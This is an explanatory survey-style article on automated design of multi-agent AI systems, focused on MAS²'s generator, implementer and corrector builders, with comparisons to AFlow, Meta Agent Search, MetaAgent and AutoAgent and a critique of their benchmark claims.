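# AI agent teams that design and configure other agent systems

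## What it means for one team of agents to build another

An agent-building team is a group of AI agents that builds another group of agents. When a user brings a task, the first group, the builder team, works out which agents the task needs, sets them up and repairs them when they fail. The second group, the target system, does the task. In *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one agent designs the target system, one configures it and one repairs it.

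### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it for particular uses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A bare model answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary for developers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

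A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. The model outputs a structured request for the tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a model with instructions and tools that runs in a loop of this kind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies a system without such a loop as a workflow or a prompt rather than an agent.

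The software around the model is called a scaffold or harness, but usage varies. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "harness" for all of this. For automated design, the important distinction is between the weights and everything else. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) formalizes it, with $\theta$ for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic such as routing. A builder can create a different agent without any training by rewriting only $\Sigma$.

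A multi-agent system is several agents that pass messages to one another. Dividing the work gives each agent a narrower job, lets one agent check another, and lets a cheap model do the easy parts. The gain is not automatic, though. When Anthropic let its model Opus 4.6 start sub-agents on BrowseComp, a test of hard web-research questions, results improved by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

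### A target system in four parts

Some questions need facts from several documents, such as whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in the same country as the architect of the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 Wikipedia-based questions of roughly this type, and builder teams are often tested on them.

One of the target systems that MAS² generated for a harder research benchmark could answer the opera house question. Wang and colleagues print its design in full. A planner writes a search query, a searcher returns up to five results, and a reader opens the documents and passes on their text. The planner then judges whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, writes a new query. After at most three rounds, an answerer writes the reply. The first round might find that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen and the second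 that Frank Gehry was born in Toronto, so the answer is no.

MAS² describes any such system as four components, $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{B} \rangle$:

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}$ | the agents | planner, searcher, reader, answerer |
| $\mathcal{P}$ | the messages each agent may send to each other agent | planner to searcher: a query; reader to answerer: document text |
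| $\mathcal{T}$ | the tools | a search engine, a document browser |
| $\mathcal{B}$ | the backbone model that powers each agent | GPT-4o for planner and answerer, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the other two |

The first three parts make a blueprint, a complete plan with no models in it yet. Because $\mathcal{B}$ is separate, the same plan can run on cheap or expensive models.

The four parts have no obvious place for the order of events, so the table doesn't record that the planner goes first or that the search ends after three rounds. In MAS², that information is in the Python code that expresses the design. *OOPMAS* (2026) puts it in a separate workflow, an executable program that coordinates the agents. Each agent consists of a role prompt, tools, a backbone model and its current state. This representation is closer to what a builder team has to write.

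The program can go wrong even when all four parts are sensible. In the printed design, the search ends if the planner's verdict contains "yes", "sufficient" or "stop". Because "insufficient" contains "sufficient", a verdict of insufficient evidence also ends the search. No error appears, and the answerer works from incomplete evidence.

The example also shows how loosely the field uses the word "agent". The searcher and the reader do not run their own loops; the program calls them when needed. By the strict test, they are steps in a workflow and the looping agent is the whole system, but most papers call them agents too.

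### Who writes the design

At first, people designed agent teams themselves. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gave developers a framework for defining agents and programming how they converse. One of its demonstrations, which is close to the example above, has one agent that fetches passages from a document store and another that answers from them. When the passages lack the answer, the second agent includes "UPDATE CONTEXT" in its reply and the first fetches more. A person thought of that rule and wrote it into a prompt. MetaGPT, another 2023 framework, also ran its agents through a workflow that its developers had set in advance.

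Then researchers automated single parts of the design process. GPTSwarm and G-Designer worked out which agents should talk to which, and MasRouter picked the models. Next, researchers built algorithms that searched for whole designs. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which varies a design, runs each version to score it, and spends more attempts on the branches that score well. After that, researchers trained single language models to write designs. MAS-GPT learned from pairs of questions and designs, and FlowReasoner learned from rewards for designs that worked. MAS² then replaced the single model with a team of agents.

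Wang and colleagues give this order of events, which ends with their own system, but the actual history is less orderly. For instance, they class *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) among the methods that rely on an outside search, although in that work a language model writes every candidate in code and the search is a loop around the model.

They object that a single designer generates a system once and deploys it. The system then runs unchanged, even though real runs meet network failures, crashed tools and missing files. This is a good argument for repair during the run but a weaker one for a team, since one model could in principle both write a design and repair it. Hu and colleagues already had their designer revise a design that threw errors, up to five times, but only during the search, before anyone used the design.

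Hu and colleagues argue for automating the design of agent systems because learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones in machine learning, and because tuning prompts, tools and workflows for each new domain is laborious. Anthropic adds that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what its model cannot do, and that these become outdated. Anthropic's engineers found that Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up long tasks too early as it neared its input limit, so they added code that cleared the input. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the code was unnecessary. If every new model requires a review of the scaffold, it helps to automate that review. But sometimes the best change is to remove part of the system, and a builder whose job is to compose teams of agents may not be the best judge of whether a single agent would be enough.

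### The three choices in automated design

Hu and colleagues define automated agent design as an optimisation problem, and anyone who sets one up has to make three choices.

The search space determines which designs are possible. An earlier method, PromptBreeder, varies only the text of prompts. Applied to the opera house system, it might improve the planner's queries, but it could never add a second reader or a fact-checker, because its search space contains no such designs. Hu and colleagues instead let the designer write Python, which can in theory express any agent system.

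Most work, including MAS², sits in between. Wang and colleagues criticise the older search methods for using only a fixed set of operators, which are ready-made steps such as a debate or a self-check. But their own generator's prompt lists six operators and includes the instruction "Do not invent new operators". The generator can still choose how to arrange the operators, because it writes ordinary code around them, with loops and conditions.

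The second choice is the search algorithm. It has to balance refining designs that already score well against trying unfamiliar ones, or it will settle on a mediocre design found early. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two places where the results of the search can build up: a store of past designs, which later attempts draw on, and a trained generator. With a trained generator, most of the searching happens during training, and the model writes a design directly when a question arrives.

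Last comes the evaluation function, which scores each candidate. Usually it is accuracy on questions with known answers, but it can take in cost, speed or safety as well. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of the field, write the common aim as making the average of

$$R(\tau; x) - \lambda C(\tau)$$

as large as possible. Here $x$ is the input and $\tau$ is the trace, the record of everything that happened in the run. $R$ is the quality of the result, $C$ is what the run cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much quality is worth how much money. With $\lambda$ at zero, a design that sends every question to twenty copies of the dearest model wins if it is right a fraction more often.

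The choices of representation, search algorithm and evaluator depend on one another. A space of all possible programs is no use if most of them crash and the search must spend compute running each one. Even a good search algorithm will miss better designs if the evaluator doesn't score them higher. Yue and colleagues conclude that the representation and the evaluator often limit the results more than the search algorithm does.

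### Once per domain, once per question, or during the run

A builder can fix the design at three moments.

The building team can design one system per domain. It compares candidate designs on a set of sample questions, keeps the best one and reuses it for every later question. AFlow and the search of Hu and colleagues work this way. The design may still contain branches, such as "if retrieval fails, retry once", but these don't make it adaptive in the sense that Yue and colleagues use, because they were written beforehand.

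The designer can create a new design for each question, just before the run, as the trained designers FlowReasoner and ScoreFlow do. The MAS² design above is an example. Its planner has instructions to find "the learning institution matching all given criteria", which would make no sense for the opera house question. Reusing the design would require rewriting that line.

The building team can also redesign the system while it is running, adding an agent or rerouting messages in response to what has just happened. MAS² writes a new system for each question and can then change it during the run.

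Later decisions can use more information, but they cost more for each question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, who are a different group from the MAS² one, tested whether a design per question is worth it. In their notation, design per domain looks for a single workflow

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(W(q_i), q_i)$$

where $q_1, \dots, q_N$ are the sample questions and $s$ scores an answer between 0 and 1. Design per question instead learns a function that turns each question $q$ into its own workflow $W_q$. They compared AFlow's single best design with ScoreFlow's fresh ones on four benchmarks. The fresh designs scored 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points higher on three of them (84.35% against 82.92% on the MATH benchmark, for example) and slightly lower on the fourth.

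They also report that AFlow's five best designs together cover about as many questions as the fresh ones answer, or more. That comparison overstates how well the reusable designs work, because it counts a question as covered if any of the five gets it right, and a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which of the five to believe. The direct comparison is more useful and shows a small benefit from tailoring. However, all four benchmarks consist of fairly uniform questions, and the case for tailoring is strongest where questions differ a lot. Designing per domain is also expensive. AFlow's search used between a million and a hundred million tokens (the word-pieces by which providers charge).

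### Two meanings of "meta-agent"

Papers on builders often call them meta-agents, but the word also has an older use. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) defines a meta-agent as an agent whose role is to construct other agents. But as Wang and colleagues note, the term typically means a coordinator that splits up a task, assigns the pieces to sub-agents and supervises them. Many products that research a topic on the web have one. Such a coordinator does not build agents, because its team exists before the task arrives.

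Xu and Tai's system separates building agents from running them. Its construction phase plans the agents, looks up documentation, writes their prompts and tool settings, and checks them. A coordinator then dispatches the subtasks in order.

Some systems both coordinate agents and build them. The MAS² paper gives ByteDance's Aime as an example of a coordinator, while Yue and colleagues class it with systems that redesign themselves during the run, because it creates new agents as it goes. When a paper mentions a meta-agent, a reader can check whether it outputs a list of assignments or a new working agent.

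### How deep the recursion goes

MAS² has only one step in which a system builds another, although Wang and colleagues call their principle "recursive self-generation", which suggests an endless series. People chose the builder team's three roles and wrote their prompts by hand, much as AutoGen's users did. The builder team then produces a target system, which answers the question.

The builders usually leave the target system's weights unchanged. For MAS², researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be the builders, but the agents they deploy run on models such as GPT-4o, which MAS² accesses over the internet and cannot alter. Builders can therefore be weaker than the models they direct, though Hu and colleagues used a stronger one, with GPT-4 writing designs for GPT-3.5 to run. In both cases, any improvement has to come from better instructions, better routing,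 or a better match of model to job.

*MetaAgent-X* (2026) is an exception. It argues that untrained workers limit what any designer can achieve, so it trains the designer together with the agents that carry out the design. On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, it beat earlier methods by up to 21.7%. Those experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to train on a single machine with eight processors. A builder that rents large models can't train them this way, though it can raise the limit by renting a better model.

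Some builders also edit themselves, which takes the recursion further. In MetaAgent-X and MAS², the recursion ends with the target system, which performs its task without building a third system.

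## Dividing the work among generator, implementer and corrector

In MAS², the generator plans the target system, the implementer chooses its models, and the corrector, which Wang and colleagues call the rectifier, repairs the system if it breaks. All three start as copies of Qwen3-8B, but they differ in their training, the information they receive and the changes they may make.

### The opera house question in MAS²

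Wang and colleagues define the builders by their inputs and outputs:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{temp}} \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}(\cdot \mid Q)$$

$$\phi \sim \pi_{\text{imp}}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{M}_{\text{temp}}, \mathbb{L}, Q)$$

$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{rec}}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{M}_t, s_t)$$

Each $\pi$ stands for one builder, and the symbols after the bar are its inputs. $Q$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{temp}}$ is the blueprint and $\mathbb{L}$ is the list of available models. The implementer's output, $\phi$, assigns one of those models to each agent. The corrector takes the current system, $\mathcal{M}_t$, and the state of the run, $s_t$, and returns a changed system.

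For the question about the two architects, the generator receives the question and a list of ready-made operators, and it writes a Python class. In the four-agent search design, the class sets up the planner, searcher, reader and answerer, and its method `run_workflow` calls them in order. The generator may not name real models. Where a model's name belongs, it writes a placeholder, so the planner's line reads:

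`self.custom = operator.Custom("llm_symbol", self.problem)`

The generator has no list of models, so it writes its plan without knowing whether GPT-4o or something much weaker will carry it out.

The implementer receives the question, the class and a catalogue that describes each model in a sentence or two. GPT-4o-mini, for example, suits light tasks where speed matters, while QwQ-32B is strong at step-by-step reasoning. The generator has already written the code and the agents' instructions, so the implementer only replaces each placeholder with a model's name, such as `gpt-4o` for the planner. It may not change anything else, even if the planner's instructions are vague or the plan has no step for checking facts.

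Then the program runs. If it fails explicitly or exceeds its budget, the corrector steps in. For example, the search engine might crash while the searcher is looking for Frank Gehry's birthplace. The corrector receives the broken class, the error log and a guide to the operators, and returns a complete corrected class, which might retry the search. The run then resumes.

In their main text, Wang and colleagues let the corrector do anything from swapping tools and rewording prompts to reworking the whole program. But the prompt in their appendix lets it edit only the necessary lines of `run_workflow`. The agents and their models are in a different method, so the corrector can't add a fact-checker or move the reader to a better model. The prompt also has no slot for the user's question, so the corrector can get the program running again but has little basis for judging whether the plan suits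 the question.

### Why a finished design may need repair

Wang and colleagues added the corrector because a design that runs unchanged can't recover when a network or a tool fails. A generator can prepare for some of these failures. The opera house design, for instance, ends the search early if the search engine returns nothing. But the generator would have to anticipate every failure, and it never receives the results of a run.

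The two repairs they print began with more mundane problems. In one, the agent that should have picked the best of three programs returned an empty choice, and the system crashed. In the other, a reviewing agent returned an empty record where the program expected two fields. Language models produce malformed output like this even when the network and tools are working, so the argument for repair applies to ordinary tasks too.

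Lin, Yang and Qin (2026) argue in *MAS-Loop* that a designer that generates a system once usually learns only whether the final answer was right. The record of the run might show that one agent never received the facts it needed, or that two agents did the same work. The designer's training doesn't use this information, so the designer has to find better plans by trial and error.

One-shot designs can be poor. Across twelve settings in *EvoMAS* (2026), systems that MAS-GPT wrote in a single pass scored between 0 and 20.6, while a plain majority vote scored between 24.1 and 44.3. Those scores don't separate systems that crashed from systems that ran and gave wrong answers, and a corrector that responds to crashes would help only with the first group.

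### Other ways to divide the work

A single agent can do all the building, as MAS-GPT does, and it can also learn from failed runs without a separate corrector. *ABSTRAL* (2026) uses one meta-agent that reads the records of past runs and revises a plain-language document about which designs suit which problems. *Skill-MAS* (2026) also uses one meta-agent, but keeps its weights fixed and improves a written skill that guides its designs. Tested with four different builder models on four benchmarks, it beat every rival method in every case but one. The exception was DeepResearchBench with the small GPT-5.4-Nano as builder, where it scored 48.90 and EvoAgent scored 52.91. With both methods, the lessons improve later designs but do not repair a system that has just crashed.

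Lin and colleagues use two builders, an Orchestrator that designs the system and a Refiner that revises it. They have no implementer because every agent in their target systems runs on the same model, so there are no models to assign. Their Refiner receives more information than the corrector in MAS². After every run, including those that finish normally, it gets the question, the design, the full record of the run and the system's final answer, but not the correct answer. It can then accept the system or patch it by adding an agent, rewriting a role, adding or removing a link between agents, changing how long an agent may reason, or switching a tool.

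This matters for the flaw in the opera house design, where a verdict of "insufficient" ends the search. The corrector in MAS² would not normally start, because the program doesn't crash. The Refiner's input would at least include the premature stop, but the patched system begins the task again, which requires a second full run.

Xu and Tai divide construction into five stages: prompt analysis, planning, research, coding and verification. If the code departs from the plan, the verifier sends it back to the coder. If knowledge is missing, the research stage runs again, and if the agents' inputs and outputs don't fit together, the planner has to revise the plan. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier rejected an agent because it returned raw text instead of separate fields and never used the search tool it had declared. In MAS², by contrast, neither the implementer nor the corrector can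 return a bad blueprint to the generator.

Xu and Tai tested their stages by removing them one at a time on DROP, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning over paragraphs, such as counting or arithmetic. The full system scored 82.7. Removing prompt analysis lowered the score by 2.4 points, planning by 3.5, research by 5.5 and verification by 7.1. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The experiment supports having a verification step, but it does not show that verification needs its own agent, because no version had one agent do all the stages.

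### Does it help to split the builder?

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) gives the usual reasons for dividing work among specialised agents: each can become good at one thing, engineers can replace one without disturbing the rest, each needs to read only what concerns it, and a failure in one need not ruin everything. These claims are about agent teams in general and apply unevenly to teams that build other agent systems.

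MAS² divides the work mainly so that each builder can be trained for its own role. Its training method, Collaborative Tree Optimization, identifies which decisions led to success and trains each builder on examples of the kind of decision it makes. The generator can then learn to plan without also having to learn to read error logs.

The argument that dividing the work saves context, the text a model has to take in at once, is less convincing here. The prompts that Wang and colleagues print for the three builders are a page or two each, so one model could easily read all of them. The argument is stronger for Xu and Tai's system, because its research stage collects web material that the other stages don't need in full.

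Splitting the work can also make faults easier to trace. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that builders such as MAS-GPT output roles, prompts and connections together, so isolating the effect of a single structural change requires a controlled re-run. With MAS², an engineer can keep the blueprint, swap the models and run the system again. If the answers improve, the implementer probably chose the models badly. This helps little when the blueprint is at fault, because the generator still produces the agents, their instructions and their connections together.

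Replaceable parts seem to be a benefit of dividing the work. Lin and colleagues found that their Refiner improved systems designed by other methods as well as those designed by its own partner. Wang and colleagues could add new models to the implementer's catalogue without retraining any of the builders.

But narrow roles leave gaps. One design that Wang and colleagues print is for HotpotQA, the benchmark whose questions resemble the opera house one. Qwen2.5-72B writes three candidate answers, QwQ-32B picks the best, and GPT-4o-mini reviews it. The program then calls a final agent to write the answer. In the printed code, this agent receives only the original problem, so the earlier work is wasted unless the operator fetches it in a way the code doesn't show. Their design for Natural Questions, another question-answering benchmark, has the same omission. The implementer can't fix it because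 it is only allowed to fill in model names, and the corrector doesn't start because nothing crashes. A single builder might also miss the mistake, but it would be allowed to fix it.

A corrector with limited powers also cannot change much of the blueprint. When the reviewing agent returned its empty record, a different model might have filled in the fields properly, but the corrector was not allowed to change models. Instead, it rewrote the program to skip both reviewing steps, which let the system run again but removed two checks the generator had planned.

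Extra builders also take time. In Xu and Tai's coding example, analysing the prompt took 122 seconds, planning took 198 and research took 474, so about 13 minutes passed before the system wrote any code for its agents. The wait is tolerable because they can reuse the resulting team for many coding problems. MAS² makes at least two builder calls for every question, though calls to an 8-billion-parameter model take little compute. Its larger risk is that the builders may set up more agents than the task needs. *ABSTRAL* measured agent teams working under fixed budgets and found a turn efficiency of only 26%, with 66% of tasks reaching the turn limit.

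A good division of labour can help a lot. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a set of financial puzzles in which a system has to find stock prices in long tables and work out which investor hit a profit target first. They designed a pipeline by hand in which one agent works out the structure of the problem, others extract the prices and do the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code compares the results. The pipeline was more accurate and cost less than the automatically generated designs, which tended to include agents with redundant roles. This evidence concerns how work is divided within the system being built, and it leaves open whether the builder should itself be a team.

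### The results, and the 19.6% headline

Wang and colleagues tested MAS² on seven benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter builders could choose from five larger models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Average of the five models alone | Best rival agent system | MAS² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 65.5 | 86.0 (ScoreFlow) | 89.3 |
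| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 36.2 | 64.8 (ScoreFlow) | 67.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 63.6 | 76.4 (ScoreFlow) | 79.1 |
| BrowseComp+ (deep research) | 9.5 | 15.8 (DyLAN) | 19.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 77.4 | 95.9 (ScoreFlow) | 97.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 63.7 | 84.7 (ScoreFlow) | 85.1 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 58.0 | 70.1 (MaAS) | 71.3 |

MAS² beats the best rival agent system on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. The abstract reports gains of up to 19.6% over state-of-the-art multi-agent systems, but in the results 19.6 is the gap on HumanEval between MAS² (97.0) and the average single model (77.4). MAS² leads ScoreFlow, the best rival agent system on HumanEval, by 1.1 points.

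The average is also easy to beat, because it includes QwQ-32B, which scored 51.8. GPT-4o alone scored 89.6. A majority vote over several GPT-4o answers scored 96.3, which is 0.7 points behind MAS², or about one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The same paper's introduction gives a more defensible figure, a gain of up to 9.3% over MaAS and ScoreFlow. This matches MAS²'s lead over ScoreFlow on BrowseComp+ (19.7 against 10.4), although DyLAN did better than ScoreFlow on that benchmark.

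Even the smaller margins may overstate MAS²'s advantage. Wang and colleagues ran each rival agent system on QwQ-32B and on GPT-4o and reported the average of the two, while MAS² could give each agent whichever model suited it. On BrowseComp+, QwQ-32B alone scored 2.8 and GPT-4o scored 13.2, so a rival could easily have done better with GPT-4o than its average suggests. Choosing models well is part of what MAS² is for, so the comparison has some value, but it can't establish that the designs themselves are better. Each score is an average of three runs with no measure of spread, and a lead of 0.4 points on MBPP could well be chance.

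The rivals have also done badly in other people's tests, so beating them is less of an achievement than "state of the art" suggests. Jwalapuram and colleagues re-tested six automatic systems, including four from the MAS² comparison (DyLAN, ADAS, AFlow and MaAS), against a majority vote over five answers from one model. Voting usually did at least as well, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where the agent systems helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MAS² paper's own tests, MAS² beats voting comfortably on some benchmarks, for example by 89.3 to 66.4 on HotpotQA, so this criticism may not fully apply to it.

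The advantage shrinks with better models. When Wang and colleagues gave MAS² access to newer models, it reached 90.6% on MATH with GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for $16.14. GPT-5-Mini alone scored 87.3% for $1.22. A cheaper pairing, GPT-5-Mini with Qwen3-Coder, reached 88.6% for $2.22, 1.3 points above the single model.

A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and its abstract repeats the claim of a 19.6% gain over state-of-the-art multi-agent systems. Several independent comparisons from 2026 did not test MAS². Jwalapuram and colleagues did not include it among the six systems they re-tested, Lin and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and *MetaAgent-X* describes it but does not run it. *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, runs AFlow, GPTSwarm, MetaAgent, W4S, AutoAgents and a single agent on GPT-5 with the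 same settings, so that any difference comes from the workflow. MAS² needs a similar independent test.

### What the ablation leaves open

Wang and colleagues measured each builder's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes or weakens one part of a system at a time. With all three trained builders, MAS² scored about 85% on MBPP. The score fell to 79.0% when they replaced the trained generator with ordinary Qwen3-8B, and to 80.4% when they used an untrained implementer. Removing the corrector lowered the score by 3.5 points on MBPP and by 6.6 on MATH, where using an untrained implementer lowered it by 6.0.

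The MAS² paper concludes that all three builders are indispensable, but its experiment doesn't test that. In two of the three ablations, the untrained generator still generated systems and the untrained implementer still chose models, so these ablations measure the value of training rather than of separating the roles. Training mattered less on HotpotQA, where MAS² scored 86.6% with an untrained generator and 87.3% with an untrained implementer, both still above ScoreFlow's 86.0%.

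The corrector's ablation is the only one that removes a role, but it also removes the second attempt at running the system. Language model outputs vary from run to run, so a system that crashed once might have worked on a second run without any edits. Comparing the corrector with plain restarts would show how much its edits add.

Wang and colleagues also omitted a more important comparison, with a single builder given equal training. They could have trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the examples for all three roles, given it the same pool of models, and let it plan, assign and repair. If it had done as well as the team, the gains would have come from the training, the choice of models or the repairs, not from dividing the work among three agents.

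The closest experiment to this one is in *MetaAgent-X*, which trains a designer together with the agents that execute its designs. In one version, the designer and executors share a single set of weights and differ only in their prompts, while in the other, each role has its own weights. The shared version scored higher on two mathematics exams, with 40.0% against 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% against 26.7% on AIME 2025. *MetaAgent-X* attributes this to the model applying what it learns in one role to the other. The result is weak evidence against specialised training, because each exam has only 30 problems, which makes the gap about two problems per exam, and because a designer and an executor divide the work differently from a generator and an implementer. The shared model also still played two roles with separate prompts, so the comparison tests the effect of separate weights but not of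 separate roles.

*MetaAgent-X* also compares its trained system with a trained single agent that solves the problems itself. Over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of the system averaged 38.3%, and the single agent of the same size averaged 29.1%. But the system's designer and executors were first trained on about 11,000 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the paper mentions no such step for the single agent. The system averaged 32.2% after that first stage alone, so some of its lead may come from those examples.

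## Designing the target system: the generator's work

A generator must choose a format for its designs and how many designs to try. In MAS², the generator writes Python around six ready-made operators and tries one design per question. Other builders use looser or stricter formats, and some compare dozens of designs before keeping one. The format also determines which of the generator's mistakes a program can catch before the system runs.

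### Free code and ready-made operations

The loosest format is ordinary Python. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm Hu and colleagues built to demonstrate automated design, uses this format. In it, the designer receives a framework of under 100 lines, with basic functions such as calling a model, and writes a single function, `forward`, that takes the task and returns the answer. For the opera house question, that function could look up both architects at once or have three readers vote on each birthplace. Hu and colleagues expect language models to write Python well because coding is a large part of their training.

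A program can check little of such a design before running it. It can confirm that the code is valid Python and that `forward` exists, but it can't tell in general whether a loop will end or whether the agent that writes the answer will ever receive the evidence. For safety, Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the designer larger pieces to work with. A design is a graph in which each node is one call to a language model and the edges determine which call comes next. Common groups of nodes are provided as operators, such as Ensemble, which combines several answers into one, and Review and Revise. An operator called Custom makes a plain call with a prompt the designer writes. The edges are Python code because a simple graph can't easily express a condition such as "search again if a birthplace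 is missing". To keep the search manageable, AFlow fixes each node's model, output format and temperature (how random the model's output is), so the designer changes only the prompts, the operators and the code between them.

With this format, a program can also check that every operator exists and receives the inputs it needs. But the code between the operators can still contain a wrong condition. In the opera house design, for example, a verdict of "insufficient" ends the search.

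The operators seem to save effort more than they add ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow scored 93.5% with its operators. Without them, the designer wrote its own voting step, and AFlow scored 93.1%.

### The opera house system as a state machine

A finite state machine is a stricter format. It has a fixed list of states, is in exactly one of them at a time, and moves between them by fixed rules. Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, had a language model design agent systems in this form. (Their system is unrelated to Xu and Tai's Meta-Agent and to MetaAgent-X.) They write a machine as

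$$\mathcal{M} = (\Sigma, S, s_0, F, \delta)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of tasks it should handle, $S$ the states, $s_0$ the starting state, $F$ the final states and $\delta$ the rule for moving between states. Each state has an agent, an instruction for that agent, a verifier that decides where to go next, and a list of listeners, the agents that receive the state's output.

The opera house system fits into five states:

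| State | Agent | Instruction | Next state | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (start) | planner | Write a query for a missing fact | Search | searcher |
| Search | searcher | Return up to five results | Read; back to Plan if there are no results | reader, planner |
| Read | reader | Open the documents and extract their text | Judge | planner, answerer |
| Judge | planner | Decide whether the text gives both birthplaces | Answer; back to Plan if one is missing | planner |
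| Answer (final) | answerer | Compare the two countries and reply | none | none |

The first pass through Plan, Search, Read and Judge finds Utzon's birthplace but not Gehry's, so the machine goes back to Plan, makes a second pass and then moves to Answer. Zhang, Liu and Xiao call such a return a traceback. In what they call a null-transition, the verifier can also keep the machine in its current state and give the agent feedback, for instance if the reader has returned only a page's navigation menu.

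The verifier is a language model with the exit conditions in its prompt. Zhang, Liu and Xiao criticise earlier state machines for moving on when the output contains a particular string, which is the mistake in the opera house design. A model that reads "the evidence is insufficient" will probably not treat that as a reason to stop. But it can misjudge other cases, nobody can check its verdicts before the run, and it adds a model call to every step. Another solution is a simple contract between agents, in which the planner fills in a field that allows only "continue" or "answer" and ordinary code tests the value exactly.

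The table makes some faults easy to find. A short program can check that every arrow leads to an existing state and that the machine can reach Answer from every state. It can also check which agents receive each state's output. In the MAS² design for HotpotQA, the last agent appears to receive none of the earlier work. If that design were written as a state machine, its last agent would be missing from every list of listeners, and the program could reject the design without running it.

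The format also has limits. The original design answers after three rounds even if the evidence is incomplete. A pure state machine has no counter, so it would need a separate copy of Judge for each round to do the same. MetaAgent instead caps the total number of transitions and treats a run that exceeds the cap as a failure, so the answerer never replies from partial evidence. Two searches also can't run at the same time unless a single state contains both.

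A traceback, which returns the team to an earlier step, helps most when something in the run, such as a failed test, shows that the step went wrong. Zhang, Liu and Xiao had MetaAgent design a team for writing small programs, such as the game Snake, and tested five of the programs on four checkpoints each. The team passed 17 of the 20 checkpoints with tracebacks and 7 without them, because the programmer otherwise never learned of bugs the tester found. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing tracebacks lowered the score only from 0.60 to 0.58.

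### A plain-language request, compiled to code

*AutoAgent* (Tang, Fan and Huang, 2026) lets people without programming skills describe the system they want. One agent turns the request into a form in XML, a text format with labelled fields. The form lists the new system's agents and the events that start each of them. A parser then checks the form against the framework's rules. If it finds a violation, it returns a detailed error and the agent rewrites the form. Only a valid form goes to the next agent, which writes the code and runs it.

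Tang and colleagues chose events over strict graphs because they found such graphs hard for language models to generate reliably. An agent starts when an event it listens for occurs. In the opera house system, the question's arrival could start a search for each architect, and the answerer could wait for both searches to finish.

The check covers the form but not the code that the second agent writes from it, so a correct form can still lead to a broken program. In one demonstration, a user asked for a financial research agent, and the first version of the code contained a syntax error. The editing agent found and fixed the error itself.

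| Format | What it can express | What a program can check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Free Python (Meta Agent Search) | any program | valid syntax, required function present |
| Operators joined by code (AFlow) | any order, condition or loop around model calls | also that operators exist and get their inputs |
| State machine (MetaAgent) | branches, loops and returns, one state at a time | also dead ends, unreachable states and missing listeners |
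| Request compiled through a form (AutoAgent) | agents that start on events, including in parallel | the form's rules, but not whether the code follows the form |

Published scores don't show which format is best, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and search methods. AutoAgent's best-known result is 73.51% on a test of multi-document questions, against 62.83% for an agent from the LangChain framework. That result comes from AutoAgent's own document-search agents, so it is weak evidence about systems that users request. A more relevant result comes from a voting system that AutoAgent built on request, using three models. It scored 75.6% on a set of mathematics problems, against 74.2% for the best of the three models alone. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically evaluated building agents from natural language.

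### Meta Agent Search, step by step

MetaAgent writes one design for a type of task and then tidies it up without scoring any alternatives. This is cheap. The design stage used about 5,400 tokens for the software tasks. But a single attempt gives the designer no chance to learn which ideas work. Meta Agent Search was an early attempt to let a designer learn this way, and it works as a loop:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between several models.
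2. The designer reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and writes it as code.
3. It reviews its own proposal twice, mainly to make sure that the idea is new.
4. The new system runs on a set of validation questions. If it throws an error, the designer revises it, up to five times.
5. The system gets a score, such as its accuracy.
6. The design enters the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

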